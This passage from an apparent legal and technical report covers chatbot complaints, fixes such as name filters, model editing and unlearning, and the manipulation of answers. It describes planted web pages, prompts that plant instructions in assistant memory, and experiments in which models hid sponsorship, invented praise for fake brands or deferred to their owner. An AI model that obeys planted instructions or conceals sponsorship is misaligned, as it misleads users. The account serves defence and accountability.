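Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. A week earlier, the English High Court had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. The Munich reasoning undermines the claim that turning a text into numbers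 means the model can't contain it, though neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

In practice, the dispute is over whether stopping the false output is enough. The Hamburg commissioner agrees that people can demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot produces. In its view, a developer that reliably stops the false output need not change the model's weights. noyb argues that a filter only hides false data that the company continues to process. If a model contains data about Venn under the EDPB's test, the developer's duties extend to the weights as well, though the developer could still argue that retraining the whole model for one person is disproportionate. Whether filters, editing and unlearning work is a separate technical question.

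The answer also affects businesses that only use a model. The commissioner considers only the developer responsible for unlawful training. Under the EDPB's opinion, a bank that deploys a model containing personal data should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and how thorough the check should be depends on the risk. A small business is unlikely to be able to investigate this itself and will have to rely on what the developer publishes.

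### What the proposed EU changes would do

On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would allow companies to process personal data to develop and run AI without asking for consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality has been disputed. The amendments are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

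The amendment would make it harder to argue that training on public web pages is unlawful from the start. An organisation with a good reason to process data would still have to keep it accurate, so false answers would remain unacceptable. The member states also want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the argument over weights would continue.

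### True facts that someone wants removed

Rectification can't remove a true statement, so a director with a real fraud conviction would have to use the right of erasure or the right to object. The right to object applies when a developer relies on legitimate interest. Once someone objects on grounds relating to their own situation, the developer has to stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

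Freedom of expression limits both demands. Article 17 exempts processing from erasure where it is necessary for freedom of expression and information, which includes the public's interest in receiving information. Courts apply this exception to search engines through the balancing test that began with *Google Spain*, and would probably apply a similar test to chatbot developers.

Article 85 separately requires each country to make exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression where these are needed to protect free speech. The CJEU interprets journalism broadly enough to include people outside the press, but it said in *Buivids* (2019) that not everything published online qualifies. A newspaper whose chatbot answers from the paper's own archive has a fair claim to the exemption. The developer of a general chatbot has a weaker claim, because nobody decides that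 a particular answer is worth publishing. The UK exemption is especially hard for developers to use, because the controller must reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest, and no employee has seen the answer.

Criminal convictions are the most difficult category. Article 10 of the GDPR permits processing of data about them only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it. A literal reading could prevent a chatbot from mentioning any conviction, including one that a homeowner needs to know about. The CJEU softened the rule for search engines in *GC and Others*. Without the same treatment, chatbots could hardly discuss recent political history, but no court appears to have extended it to them.

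The developer can more easily defend mentioning the regulator's fine against Tarnbeck. If the fine was an administrative penalty against the company, it is probably not a conviction, and it is Venn's personal data only where an answer connects Venn to it. If Venn objects, the developer can rely on the same reasons that would probably defeat a delisting request.

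## Choosing between blocking a name, correcting an answer and changing the model

OpenAI told Schrems that it could block answers about him but could not correct the birthday they gave. Developers can also change a model's input or check its output, often within hours. Changing the weights is slower and can have unexpected effects. They can also take the product offline.

### Blocking the name

A name filter, which stops an answer when a listed name appears, is tempting when a lawyer sets a deadline, because staff can add a name in minutes without first finding the cause of the false claim.

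ChatGPT users discovered such a filter in late November 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left did the same, presumably because the answer would have contained the name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names with this effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

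Three of the people whose names were blocked had complained about ChatGPT. Hood had threatened to sue, Turley had written about the harassment claim it invented, and Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests to OpenAI. Nobody found a reason for blocking Faber's name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had never complained, so he asked OpenAI why his name was blocked. According to his essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), the company said that the filter dated from early 2023 and covered a tiny number of names, because of either privacy requests or persistent hallucinations. Staff had apparently spot-checked a few professors and disliked what the model invented about him. Deccan Herald reports that an OpenAI tool had wrongly flagged the name "David Mayer" for privacy protection and that the company unblocked it within days.

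Hanff described a filter on his own name in 2023. Binns and Edwards object that such filters block too little and too much, and Zittrain's experience supports this. ChatGPT wrote about him normally if it used his middle initial or called him "banana". But when he asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. Someone who didn't know the answer could have thought the list was complete.

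A filter also affects everyone who shares the blocked name. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer and ran into the same problem. A real David Mayer could not have used the chatbot to improve a CV with his name at the top. After OpenAI removed the block, ChatGPT answered that the name could refer to several people and asked for more details, according to Entrepreneur. That would have been a better response from the start because it reduces the risk of mixing up two people, as happened to Battle.

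Entrepreneur also mentions a theory from the technology site Ars Technica that blocked names let attackers interfere with the chatbot. For example, a company could put a blocked name in the small print of its contracts so that customers could not get the chatbot to summarize them.

People may not know they are on the list. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain argues that developers should disclose interventions like these, because they can involve social and moral judgments as well as technical ones.

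Techdirt suggests that hard-coded blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but considers them neither scalable nor sensible. A block can still be useful for a few days if a false accusation puts someone in danger, as long as the chatbot tells users it is withholding something and the block has an end date. For most complaints, filtering the claim is better than blocking the name. For example, a second model can read each draft answer and remove any statement that Orla Venn has a fraud conviction. This filter will miss some wordings and add a little delay, but the chatbot can still mention the regulator's fine.

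### Correcting the answer without changing the model

The developer can also instruct the model to avoid mentioning certain people. Binns and Edwards describe an instruction that lists everyone who has asked for erasure. This has much the same effect as a name filter but is less reliable. It could also expose the people it is meant to protect, because users sometimes extract these instructions, as Zittrain points out.

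A general rule is more useful because it would also protect people who have never complained. The developer could instruct the model to mention a criminal conviction only if a fetched page supports it and clearly concerns the same person. The model won't follow the rule every time, and it may become too cautious about well-documented crimes, so staff should test it on people with real convictions as well as on Venn.

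Starbuck's case against Google shows why correcting one claim at a time may not be enough. Besides the claim about the Capitol riot, Adams's list includes allegations that Starbuck falsely claimed military service, pressured performers in the adult film industry, and had a 2001 conviction for assault. Correcting only the riot claim would have left the others in place.

Better retrieval can base a model's answers on evidence instead of guesses. The developer can rank court and regulator records above trade blogs, exclude a page known to be wrong, and check that a page matches the person's employer and town. These changes take hours or days. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web, which suggests this approach can work well. But Binns and Edwards warn that a model may summarise a good page badly or add material from its weights. Excluding a whole news site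 because of one bad article also removes its accurate reporting.

If a false answer comes from a web page, correcting the page helps every chatbot and reader that uses it. The developer can't do this alone, and a publisher may take weeks or refuse. Venn is often better placed to ask, because the article is about Venn and the law may require the publisher to correct it. Until the page changes, the developer can exclude it from answers about Venn's record. After the correction, copies may remain on other sites, and a model that had already learned the false claim may still repeat it.

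### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing tries to change a single fact without retraining the model. An early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Binns and Edwards mention an example from that work, in which the edit changes the sport the model associates with Marián Hossa, an ice hockey player, to baseball.

ROME relies on the idea that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table. A matrix *W* turns a vector *k*, which represents the name, into a vector *v*, which carries facts about that person. The edit has four steps.

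1. Find where the model recalls the fact. The researchers scramble the name so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore parts of its original internal activity one at a time. The parts that bring back the right answer are the most important, and they tend to be in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the name.
2. Calculate *k* by running the model on several short texts that end in "Marián Hossa" and averaging the vectors that reach *W*.
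3. Search for a new *v* that makes the model answer "baseball", while penalising changes to its general description of Hossa.
4. Change *W* so that it turns *k* into the new *v*.

The formula for the last step is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *C* summarises the vectors that *W* usually receives, and the researchers estimate it from a large sample of text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. The edit's effect on any other vector depends on how much that vector overlaps with *k* after the adjustment by *C*, so names whose vectors overlap little with *k* should keep their old facts.

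This design does not suit Venn's complaint. ROME replaces one answer with another, but a conviction that never happened has no correct court or date to substitute. If the model invents the claim from what it associates with company directors, there may also be no stored fact to edit. Because *k* represents a name, the edit could also change answers about other people named Orla Venn.

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests, which *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) sets out. Reliability means the original question gets the new answer. Generalisation means reworded versions of the question do too. Locality means the model still gets unrelated facts right. The paper uses three rewordings and three neighbouring facts for each edit, which is also a good minimum when testing a fix for a complaint.

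Edits often fail even the first test under realistic conditions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied leading editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly. The edited models averaged 38.5% accuracy when they had to answer as they would for a user, far below the results earlier papers reported. Those papers used easier tests, which typically fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its answer at the right length.

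An edited model may also produce the new words without using the new fact consistently. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked edited models to judge whether statements of the edited fact were true or false. Every editing method did much worse on this task than on producing the edited words, although the two should be about equally hard. A chatbot could correctly answer "What was Venn convicted of?" and still say yes when a user asks whether Venn is a convicted fraudster.

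Related questions are also difficult, because the model must combine the edited fact with other information. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on two-step questions of this kind. For example, a user might ask whether Tarnbeck can bid for a contract that excludes firms with convicted directors. The question doesn't mention Venn or fraud, but a model that still encodes the false claim could answer it incorrectly.

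Further training can undo an edit, according to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), which tested GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2. Fine-tuning all the weights damaged a much larger share of edits than LoRA and DoRA, two methods that train only a small set of added values. With one editing method, fine-tuning removed a larger proportion of the edits when more had been made. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also made some failed edits work, so a developer can't assume that an edit will keep behaving as it did in testing.

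These were small or old models, and a leading developer may have better methods. But before relying on an edit for Venn, the developer would need to show that it works for both ordinary and true-or-false questions, and that it still works after the next round of training.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if certain documents had never been in its training data. A common method is to train the model further so that it assigns those documents a lower probability. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but Binns and Edwards report that it makes the model worse at other tasks, and that the decline tends to grow with the amount of material removed.

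A developer can plan for unlearning by training in segments and saving the weights before each one. To remove a document, it goes back to the weights saved before the segment that contained it and retrains from there without the document. This only works if the developer trained the model this way from the start.

Most tests of unlearning measure whether a document has been removed from a model. Removing information about a person is different, because one person may appear in hundreds of articles that may also mention other people. Binns and Edwards expect unlearning to suit people who appear online often enough for a model to learn about them but not so often that removal becomes impractical. Venn may be one of them. But if unlearning removed the few true facts about Venn and the model still partly recognized the name, it might generate even more false claims.

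Unlearning can also hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning methods that aim to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by rounding the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it. A developer should test the version its customers use, because unlearning that works in the original model may fail once the model is compressed.

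Retraining without the false pages is the surest way to remove a claim that the model learned from them. Retraining a large model takes months and costs far too much to do for a single complaint. It won't help if the model invented the claim, because there is no false page to leave out. It also changes the model's other answers, so staff would have to test everything again.

Developers train new models regularly anyway, so they can save up corrections for the next one. An old false claim may disappear in the new model, as the one about Hood did, or it may come back, so staff should repeat the tests for old complaints whenever a new model comes out.

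### Withdrawing the product

Google took its Gemma model off a website in 2025 after a complaint from a US senator. In a letter of 30 October, Blackburn (2025), a Republican from Tennessee, told Google's chief executive that when Gemma was asked whether she had been accused of rape, it invented an accusation involving a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. The campaign was in 1998, and the links Gemma supplied led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Blackburn had also raised Gemma's false claims about Starbuck.

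On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models. VentureBeat quotes Google as saying that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it had never meant the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface. Google's explanation doesn't mention Blackburn, but the timing suggests that a senator's complaint gets quicker results than an activist's, since Starbuck had first complained about Google's AI almost two years earlier.

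Removing Gemma immediately stopped all its answers on that site, both false and useful. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether developers' existing projects there would survive. The removal did not affect copies elsewhere, because anyone can download Gemma's weights. In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications.

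That objection is sound. Blackburn's other main argument is weaker. She wrote that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent the accusation, and that this proved Google could have prevented it. Gemini's answer shows that Google can build a system that handles this question properly, but the same safeguards might not work in a small model that other people download and modify.

The Next Web (2026) reports that two models from the newer Gemma 4 family were available in AI Studio by April 2026. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone replace an old copy. Developers therefore need to test a model for made-up criminal accusations before they release its weights.

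Withdrawing a model is reasonable if it invents serious accusations about many people and narrower fixes have failed. It would be far out of proportion to a complaint from one solar company.

### Deciding Tarnbeck's three complaints

Suppose the court confirms that Venn has no conviction and the tests show that the model invented the claim, so there is no bad page to exclude.

The developer should remove this claim from answers the same day, using a check that looks for the claim and not just for the name. It should then add the general rule about convictions and include similar cases when it next trains the model to abstain. If a homeowner asks directly, the chatbot can search and answer that it found no reliable source for a conviction. It shouldn't volunteer this in other answers, because "Orla Venn has no fraud conviction" would suggest fraud to people who had never heard the claim.

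Staff then repeat the sampling test with reworded, leading and true-or-false questions, and with questions about Tarnbeck that don't mention Venn. They also check that the chatbot still reports the fine. The reply to Venn should explain what the developer changed, give the test results and say how to report the claim if it comes back. It shouldn't promise that the model will never make the claim again.

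The answer should still mention the fine, because it happened and it matters to someone about to pay a deposit. It should name the regulator, link to the decision, and give the date and the reason. If Tarnbeck has appealed or fixed the problem, it should say so. "The regulator fined Tarnbeck in March 2025 for overstating customers' savings" is more useful to a homeowner, and fairer to the company, than "Tarnbeck has been in trouble with regulators".

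The claim that the service is poor needs rewording. Tarnbeck is entitled to a fair summary, but not to the removal of every complaint. If the chatbot can find reviews, it could answer that 14 of 40 reviewers on a named site complained about slow repairs, while 19 praised the installation. The homeowner can then judge how much that matters, and the developer no longer has to defend its own verdict. If there are no reviews to cite, the chatbot should leave the claim out.

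A blanket filter on "Tarnbeck Solar" and "Orla Venn" would have satisfied the lawyers sooner, but it would also have blocked customers' legitimate questions. A homeowner who asked whether any regulator had fined the company would have got an error message. So would someone who pasted in a Tarnbeck contract and asked about the cancellation terms, or a customer who wanted help writing to the company about a faulty panel. A comparison of local installers might have left Tarnbeck out without explanation, which would have cost the company sales. Anyone who had heard the fraud rumour could not have used the chatbot to find out that it was false.

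### A decision table for new demands

Staff can use the same approach for other complaints once they have checked the disputed statement and looked for its cause. A threat to sue may affect how quickly they act, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false.

| What staff find | What to do | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a false claim | Remove the claim from answers and require a source for similar ones | Rewordings, related questions and nearby true facts |
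| A fetched page is wrong | Exclude the page and tell its publisher | The same questions with and without retrieval |
| The model misread an accurate page | Keep the page, and add a clearer source or check answers against it | Questions that rely on that page |
| The model mixed up two people or companies | Match details such as employer and place, and ask the user if it is still unclear | Questions about both of them |
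| The claim is true and still relevant | Keep it, with its source and date | Whether answers still include it |
| The claim is true but old, or the case has moved on | Weigh its age against its present use, and add the outcome if it stays | Whether the outcome appears with the claim |
| The claim is an opinion | Attribute it and include other views, or drop it if there is no source | Whether the model still presents it as fact |
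| Staff can't tell whether the claim is true | Attribute it to a reliable source, or leave it out if there is none | Whether the model still presents it as fact |
| A false claim is dangerous and keeps coming back | Block the name for a short time, with a notice to users and an end date | Whether a narrower fix now works |

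## How promotion, planted content and owners' interests shape answers

Tarnbeck can change what a chatbot tells homeowners without the developer's involvement, by influencing the web pages that the chatbot retrieves. Suppose it publishes an article called "The county's five most trusted solar installers" and ranks itself first. When someone asks a chatbot for a trusted installer, the chatbot may find the article and repeat the ranking.

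The same method can keep a true claim out of a chatbot's answer. A chatbot reads only a handful of pages for each question, so flattering pages can displace the regulator's decision even though it is still online. Eliminalia used fake news sites to do the same in search results.

### Where publicity becomes manipulation

Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing or placing web content so that AI systems mention or favour a chosen name. Much of it is ordinary publicity. If Tarnbeck lists its prices in plain text, publishes its certificates and asks real customers for reviews, chatbots will probably describe it more accurately.

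Honest and dishonest promotion are hard to separate because both change the text that the model reads. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore proposes judging content by whether it is true, whether a rewritten page keeps its meaning, whether readers can tell who is behind it, and whether it contains hidden instructions. It doesn't treat the wish to be visible as the problem. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI recommendations, grades claims of authority similarly. Citing a real certificate or clinical trial is legitimate, writing "clinically proven" without a source is a grey area, and inventing a trial may be false advertising.

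Fake reviews mislead people because they are false, but a paid article can be entirely accurate and still mislead them if it looks like journalism. Text meant only for machines, such as white letters on a white background, is the hardest to defend because the people who might object to it can't see it.

Google's spam policies ban hidden text and paid links that aren't labelled in the page's code. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the added wording to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules rather than adding new ones.

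Tarnbeck's list of trusted installers is a less obvious case. A human reader who saw the list on the company's website, under its logo, would recognise it as advertising. A chatbot may leave out that context and present the ranking as fact. Most of the fault then lies with the chatbot, which could avoid the problem by naming Tarnbeck as the source.

### How far a placed page can move an answer

The term GEO comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, 2023), which presented the technique as a way for website owners to keep some control over how AI search engines show their work. The paper tested nine ways of rewriting web pages and measured each page's visibility, meaning roughly how much of the answer drew on it, with extra weight for sentences near the start. The best rewrites added quotations, statistics and references, and raised visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing a page with keywords helped little. The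 results varied by subject.

The model already had those pages among its sources. Getting a page retrieved is a separate problem, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* finds strong evidence only that a page can change the answer once it has been retrieved. Visibility also depends on the date, the user's location, the wording of the question and chance, so a marketer who promises Tarnbeck 40% is overselling.

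Planted content sometimes reaches chatbot answers easily. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website, which gets little traffic, ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip that manipulating chatbots could be as easy as writing a blog post. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, AI tools including ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating the claim by the next day.

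The test worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject, so Germain's page was the only one to find. A question about the best phone would have brought up hundreds of competing pages. Relatively little has been written about Orla Venn, so a single new page could easily be the most relevant result for a question about Venn's past.

Businesses already sell planted recommendations as a service. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster exposed companies that seeded the web with fake reviews and got a made-up brand into the top recommendations of major Chinese AI assistants within hours. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) cites that case as the reason for its experiment, the most thorough so far on planted recommendations.

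The researchers chose 225 real products in 15 categories and saved ten real search results for each. In some of these pages, they replaced the leading brand with one that doesn't exist, changing nothing else. Twelve models then answered a shopper's question using the pages. When the models had no pages to read, the fake names appeared in only 0.3% of answers, so nearly all the fake recommendations came from the swap.

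With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake brand 42.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model. When a model recommended the fake brand, it put that brand first in 57% of cases. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, for example, was about three times Gemini 3 Flash's.

When it was the first search result, a single altered page got the fake brand into 27% of answers from the two most vulnerable models. The same page had almost no effect in second to tenth place. The first position is often not hard to capture, because in 52.4% of the searches it was held by a forum, blog or similar site where anyone with an account can post.

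The models recommended fake restaurants and other dining options 81.7% of the time, but fake phones and computers only 22.8% of the time. They recommended fakes less often in categories where different models named the same real brands when given no pages to read (a correlation of −0.65). People who want advice on a local solar installer are probably in the more vulnerable group, because a model has little knowledge of its own to compare with what it reads.

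The models also invented reasons to trust the fake brand. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a made-up screen protector, with praise for things like its standing in technical communities. The altered pages named the brand but contained none of this praise.

Luo and Chen ensured that the planted text reached the model, and they gave the fake brand a real product's write-up. A company starting from nothing would have to achieve both itself. But the researchers did not search for the most effective wording, as a paid operator would. A smaller test with English pages produced similar rates for eight of the twelve models.

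### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

A company can also try to influence a chatbot directly. Many chatbots now store facts and preferences between conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opens the reader's own chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also instructs the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the chatbot follows the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

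Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

Those figures are for attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many succeeded. It says that success varied between assistants and that some of the behaviour no longer works. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links. Still, the motive is plain, and the technique needs no skill because free ready-made tools are available.

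If one homeowner's chatbot keeps praising Tarnbeck but doesn't do so in fresh conversations with memory switched off, staff investigating the complaint should check that user's saved memories before the model's weights.

### Keeping advertisements out of the answer

Advertising gives the developer its own reason to shape an answer. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 31 August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and they now reach 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

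OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it always labels them. The system that chooses ads runs separately from the one that writes the reply. EconoTimes explains that the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible matches. A language model trained for the purpose then reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson (2026) adds in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system runs an auction among advertisers.

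The conversation influences the adverts but isn't supposed to be influenced by them. This is a good design, because a model can't favour an advertiser for paying if it has no information about who paid. But if a developer trained its model to prefer conversations that end in a click, the answers could still become more commercial over time, even if no advert ever reached the model. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI does this, but a diagram of the advertising system can't rule it out.

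Advertisers may also care about what appears beside their adverts, and OpenAI is developing "brand suitability" tools for them. If solar companies kept their adverts out of conversations about regulators' fines, the developer would earn less from candid answers than from bland ones.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

A business that builds on someone else's model may not separate ads from answers. It can write its sponsors' names into the model's instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* with 23 models and an imaginary flight-booking service. The instructions suggested giving priority to certain airlines but didn't strictly require it. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price.

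Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers varied the customer's wealth *w* and the commission rate *r*, and fitted this model of the probability of recommending the sponsored flight:

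*P* = σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but the commission had an inconsistent effect. The suggestion to favour a sponsor seems to have mattered more than the amount of money involved.

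In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the ordinary flight and asked the model to book it. Most models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they failed to make the sponsorship clear 65% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89% of these cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%, though Claude hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one.

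Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' prices, times or stops, so a check for false claims alone would have passed almost every answer.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. In another test, a user described being in financial trouble to models instructed to promote payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such loans or lenders in all 200 trials. The count came from a keyword search, so it could include warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 answers suggested these were rare.

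The replication also shows how easily a grading error can produce a reassuring result. Maier and colleagues first found that models hid the sponsorship in only 3% of cases. But the grading model had been reading the other models' private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the instructions, and it counted this as telling the customer. With the reasoning removed, the open models hid the sponsorship in 72% of cases on average.

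### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read ebooks choose one to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, and others used one of five chatbots.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
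|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the two placement conditions could be due to chance. Persuasion by the chatbot had a large effect, which labels didn't significantly reduce. This supports keeping adverts out of the conversation, because a labelled card beside a neutral answer is much more like the condition in the second row than the one in the fourth.

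The stakes were low. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the promotion. A homeowner spending thousands of pounds on an installer might be more careful, but would also have more to lose.

### Models and their owners

There is less evidence on whether models favour the companies that made them. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six kinds of manipulation, including brand bias, such as rating the developer's own chatbot above its competitors. The researchers tested 14 models from five companies and concluded that some favoured their developers' products. But a model can praise its maker's product because the product is good or because the training data is full of praise for it, so researchers need to compare its answers with those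 other companies' models give to the same questions.

Retrieval can introduce a similar bias. Search Engine Journal reports that the analytics firm SE Ranking found Google's AI Mode increasingly citing Google's own properties. That would be worrying if those citations displaced better sources, but the share of citations alone can't show whether they do, because Google owns some very large sites, including YouTube.

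The best-documented cases of deference to an owner involve Grok. In February 2025, users who displayed Grok 3's reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had changed the instructions without approval. xAI removed the instruction.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It promised stricter review and started publishing the instructions. Publishing them was an improvement because it let outsiders check at least that part of the system.

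A model can consult its owner's views without being instructed to. In July 2025, users saw Grok 4 search for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on controversial subjects, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the model's instructions that called for it. xAI said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

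In November 2025 Grok repeatedly gave Musk extravagant praise, ranking him above famous athletes for fitness. Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. Leading questions can produce flattery, but a fair test would require asking Grok the same questions about other people, and Musk's explanation included no such comparison.

xAI's account of the July incident is the most convincing, since the visible reasoning supports it. It is also the most troubling for other developers. Any model that has learned who made it could reason the same way about its maker's reputation, and most users would never see it do so.

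### What developers' own rules promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules against letting the company's interests shape a model's answers. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. The Model Spec also forbids models to steer users towards an agenda of their own by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

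In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to assess the company's conduct and products as candidly as anyone else's. If Claude would normally help a journalist with a critical story, it should help in the same way when the story is about Anthropic. A month later the company announced that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

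In one important exception, the constitution lets Claude consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour would cause Anthropic. A threat to sue over a false claim that someone was convicted fits this exception, and so might a threat to sue over an accurate report of a fine, unless Anthropic makes clear that pressure alone is no reason to withhold a true claim.

Both documents also let a business that builds on the model adjust its behaviour within limits, so a shop's chatbot may promote the shop's own goods. The problem in the flight experiments was the failure to disclose who was paying, and neither company's honesty principles seem to support that. These rules describe how a developer wants a model to behave, and only tests can show how closely it does so.

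### The law on hidden advertising

Consumer law is stricter than these promises because regulators can enforce it. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. In 2020 the commission applied it to LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of lenders as objective while selling places in them, and the operators paid $350,000. Section 5 would probably apply in the same way to a chatbot that recommended installers because they had paid.

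Wu and colleagues suggest that hiding sponsorship or obscuring prices could break the same law. Deception under the Act doesn't depend on intent, so a business couldn't defend itself by saying it never told the model to hide sponsorship.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher place. It also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. It is debatable whether a chatbot's paragraph counts as a search result, but a ranked list of installers in reply to a shopper's question comes close. The UK has similar bans, and since April 2025 its competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

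All three also prohibit fake reviews. Those rules target the company that plants or buys the reviews, and a developer whose model unknowingly repeats such reviews is in a much better legal position. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a chatbot's recommendation yet.

### How well the defences work

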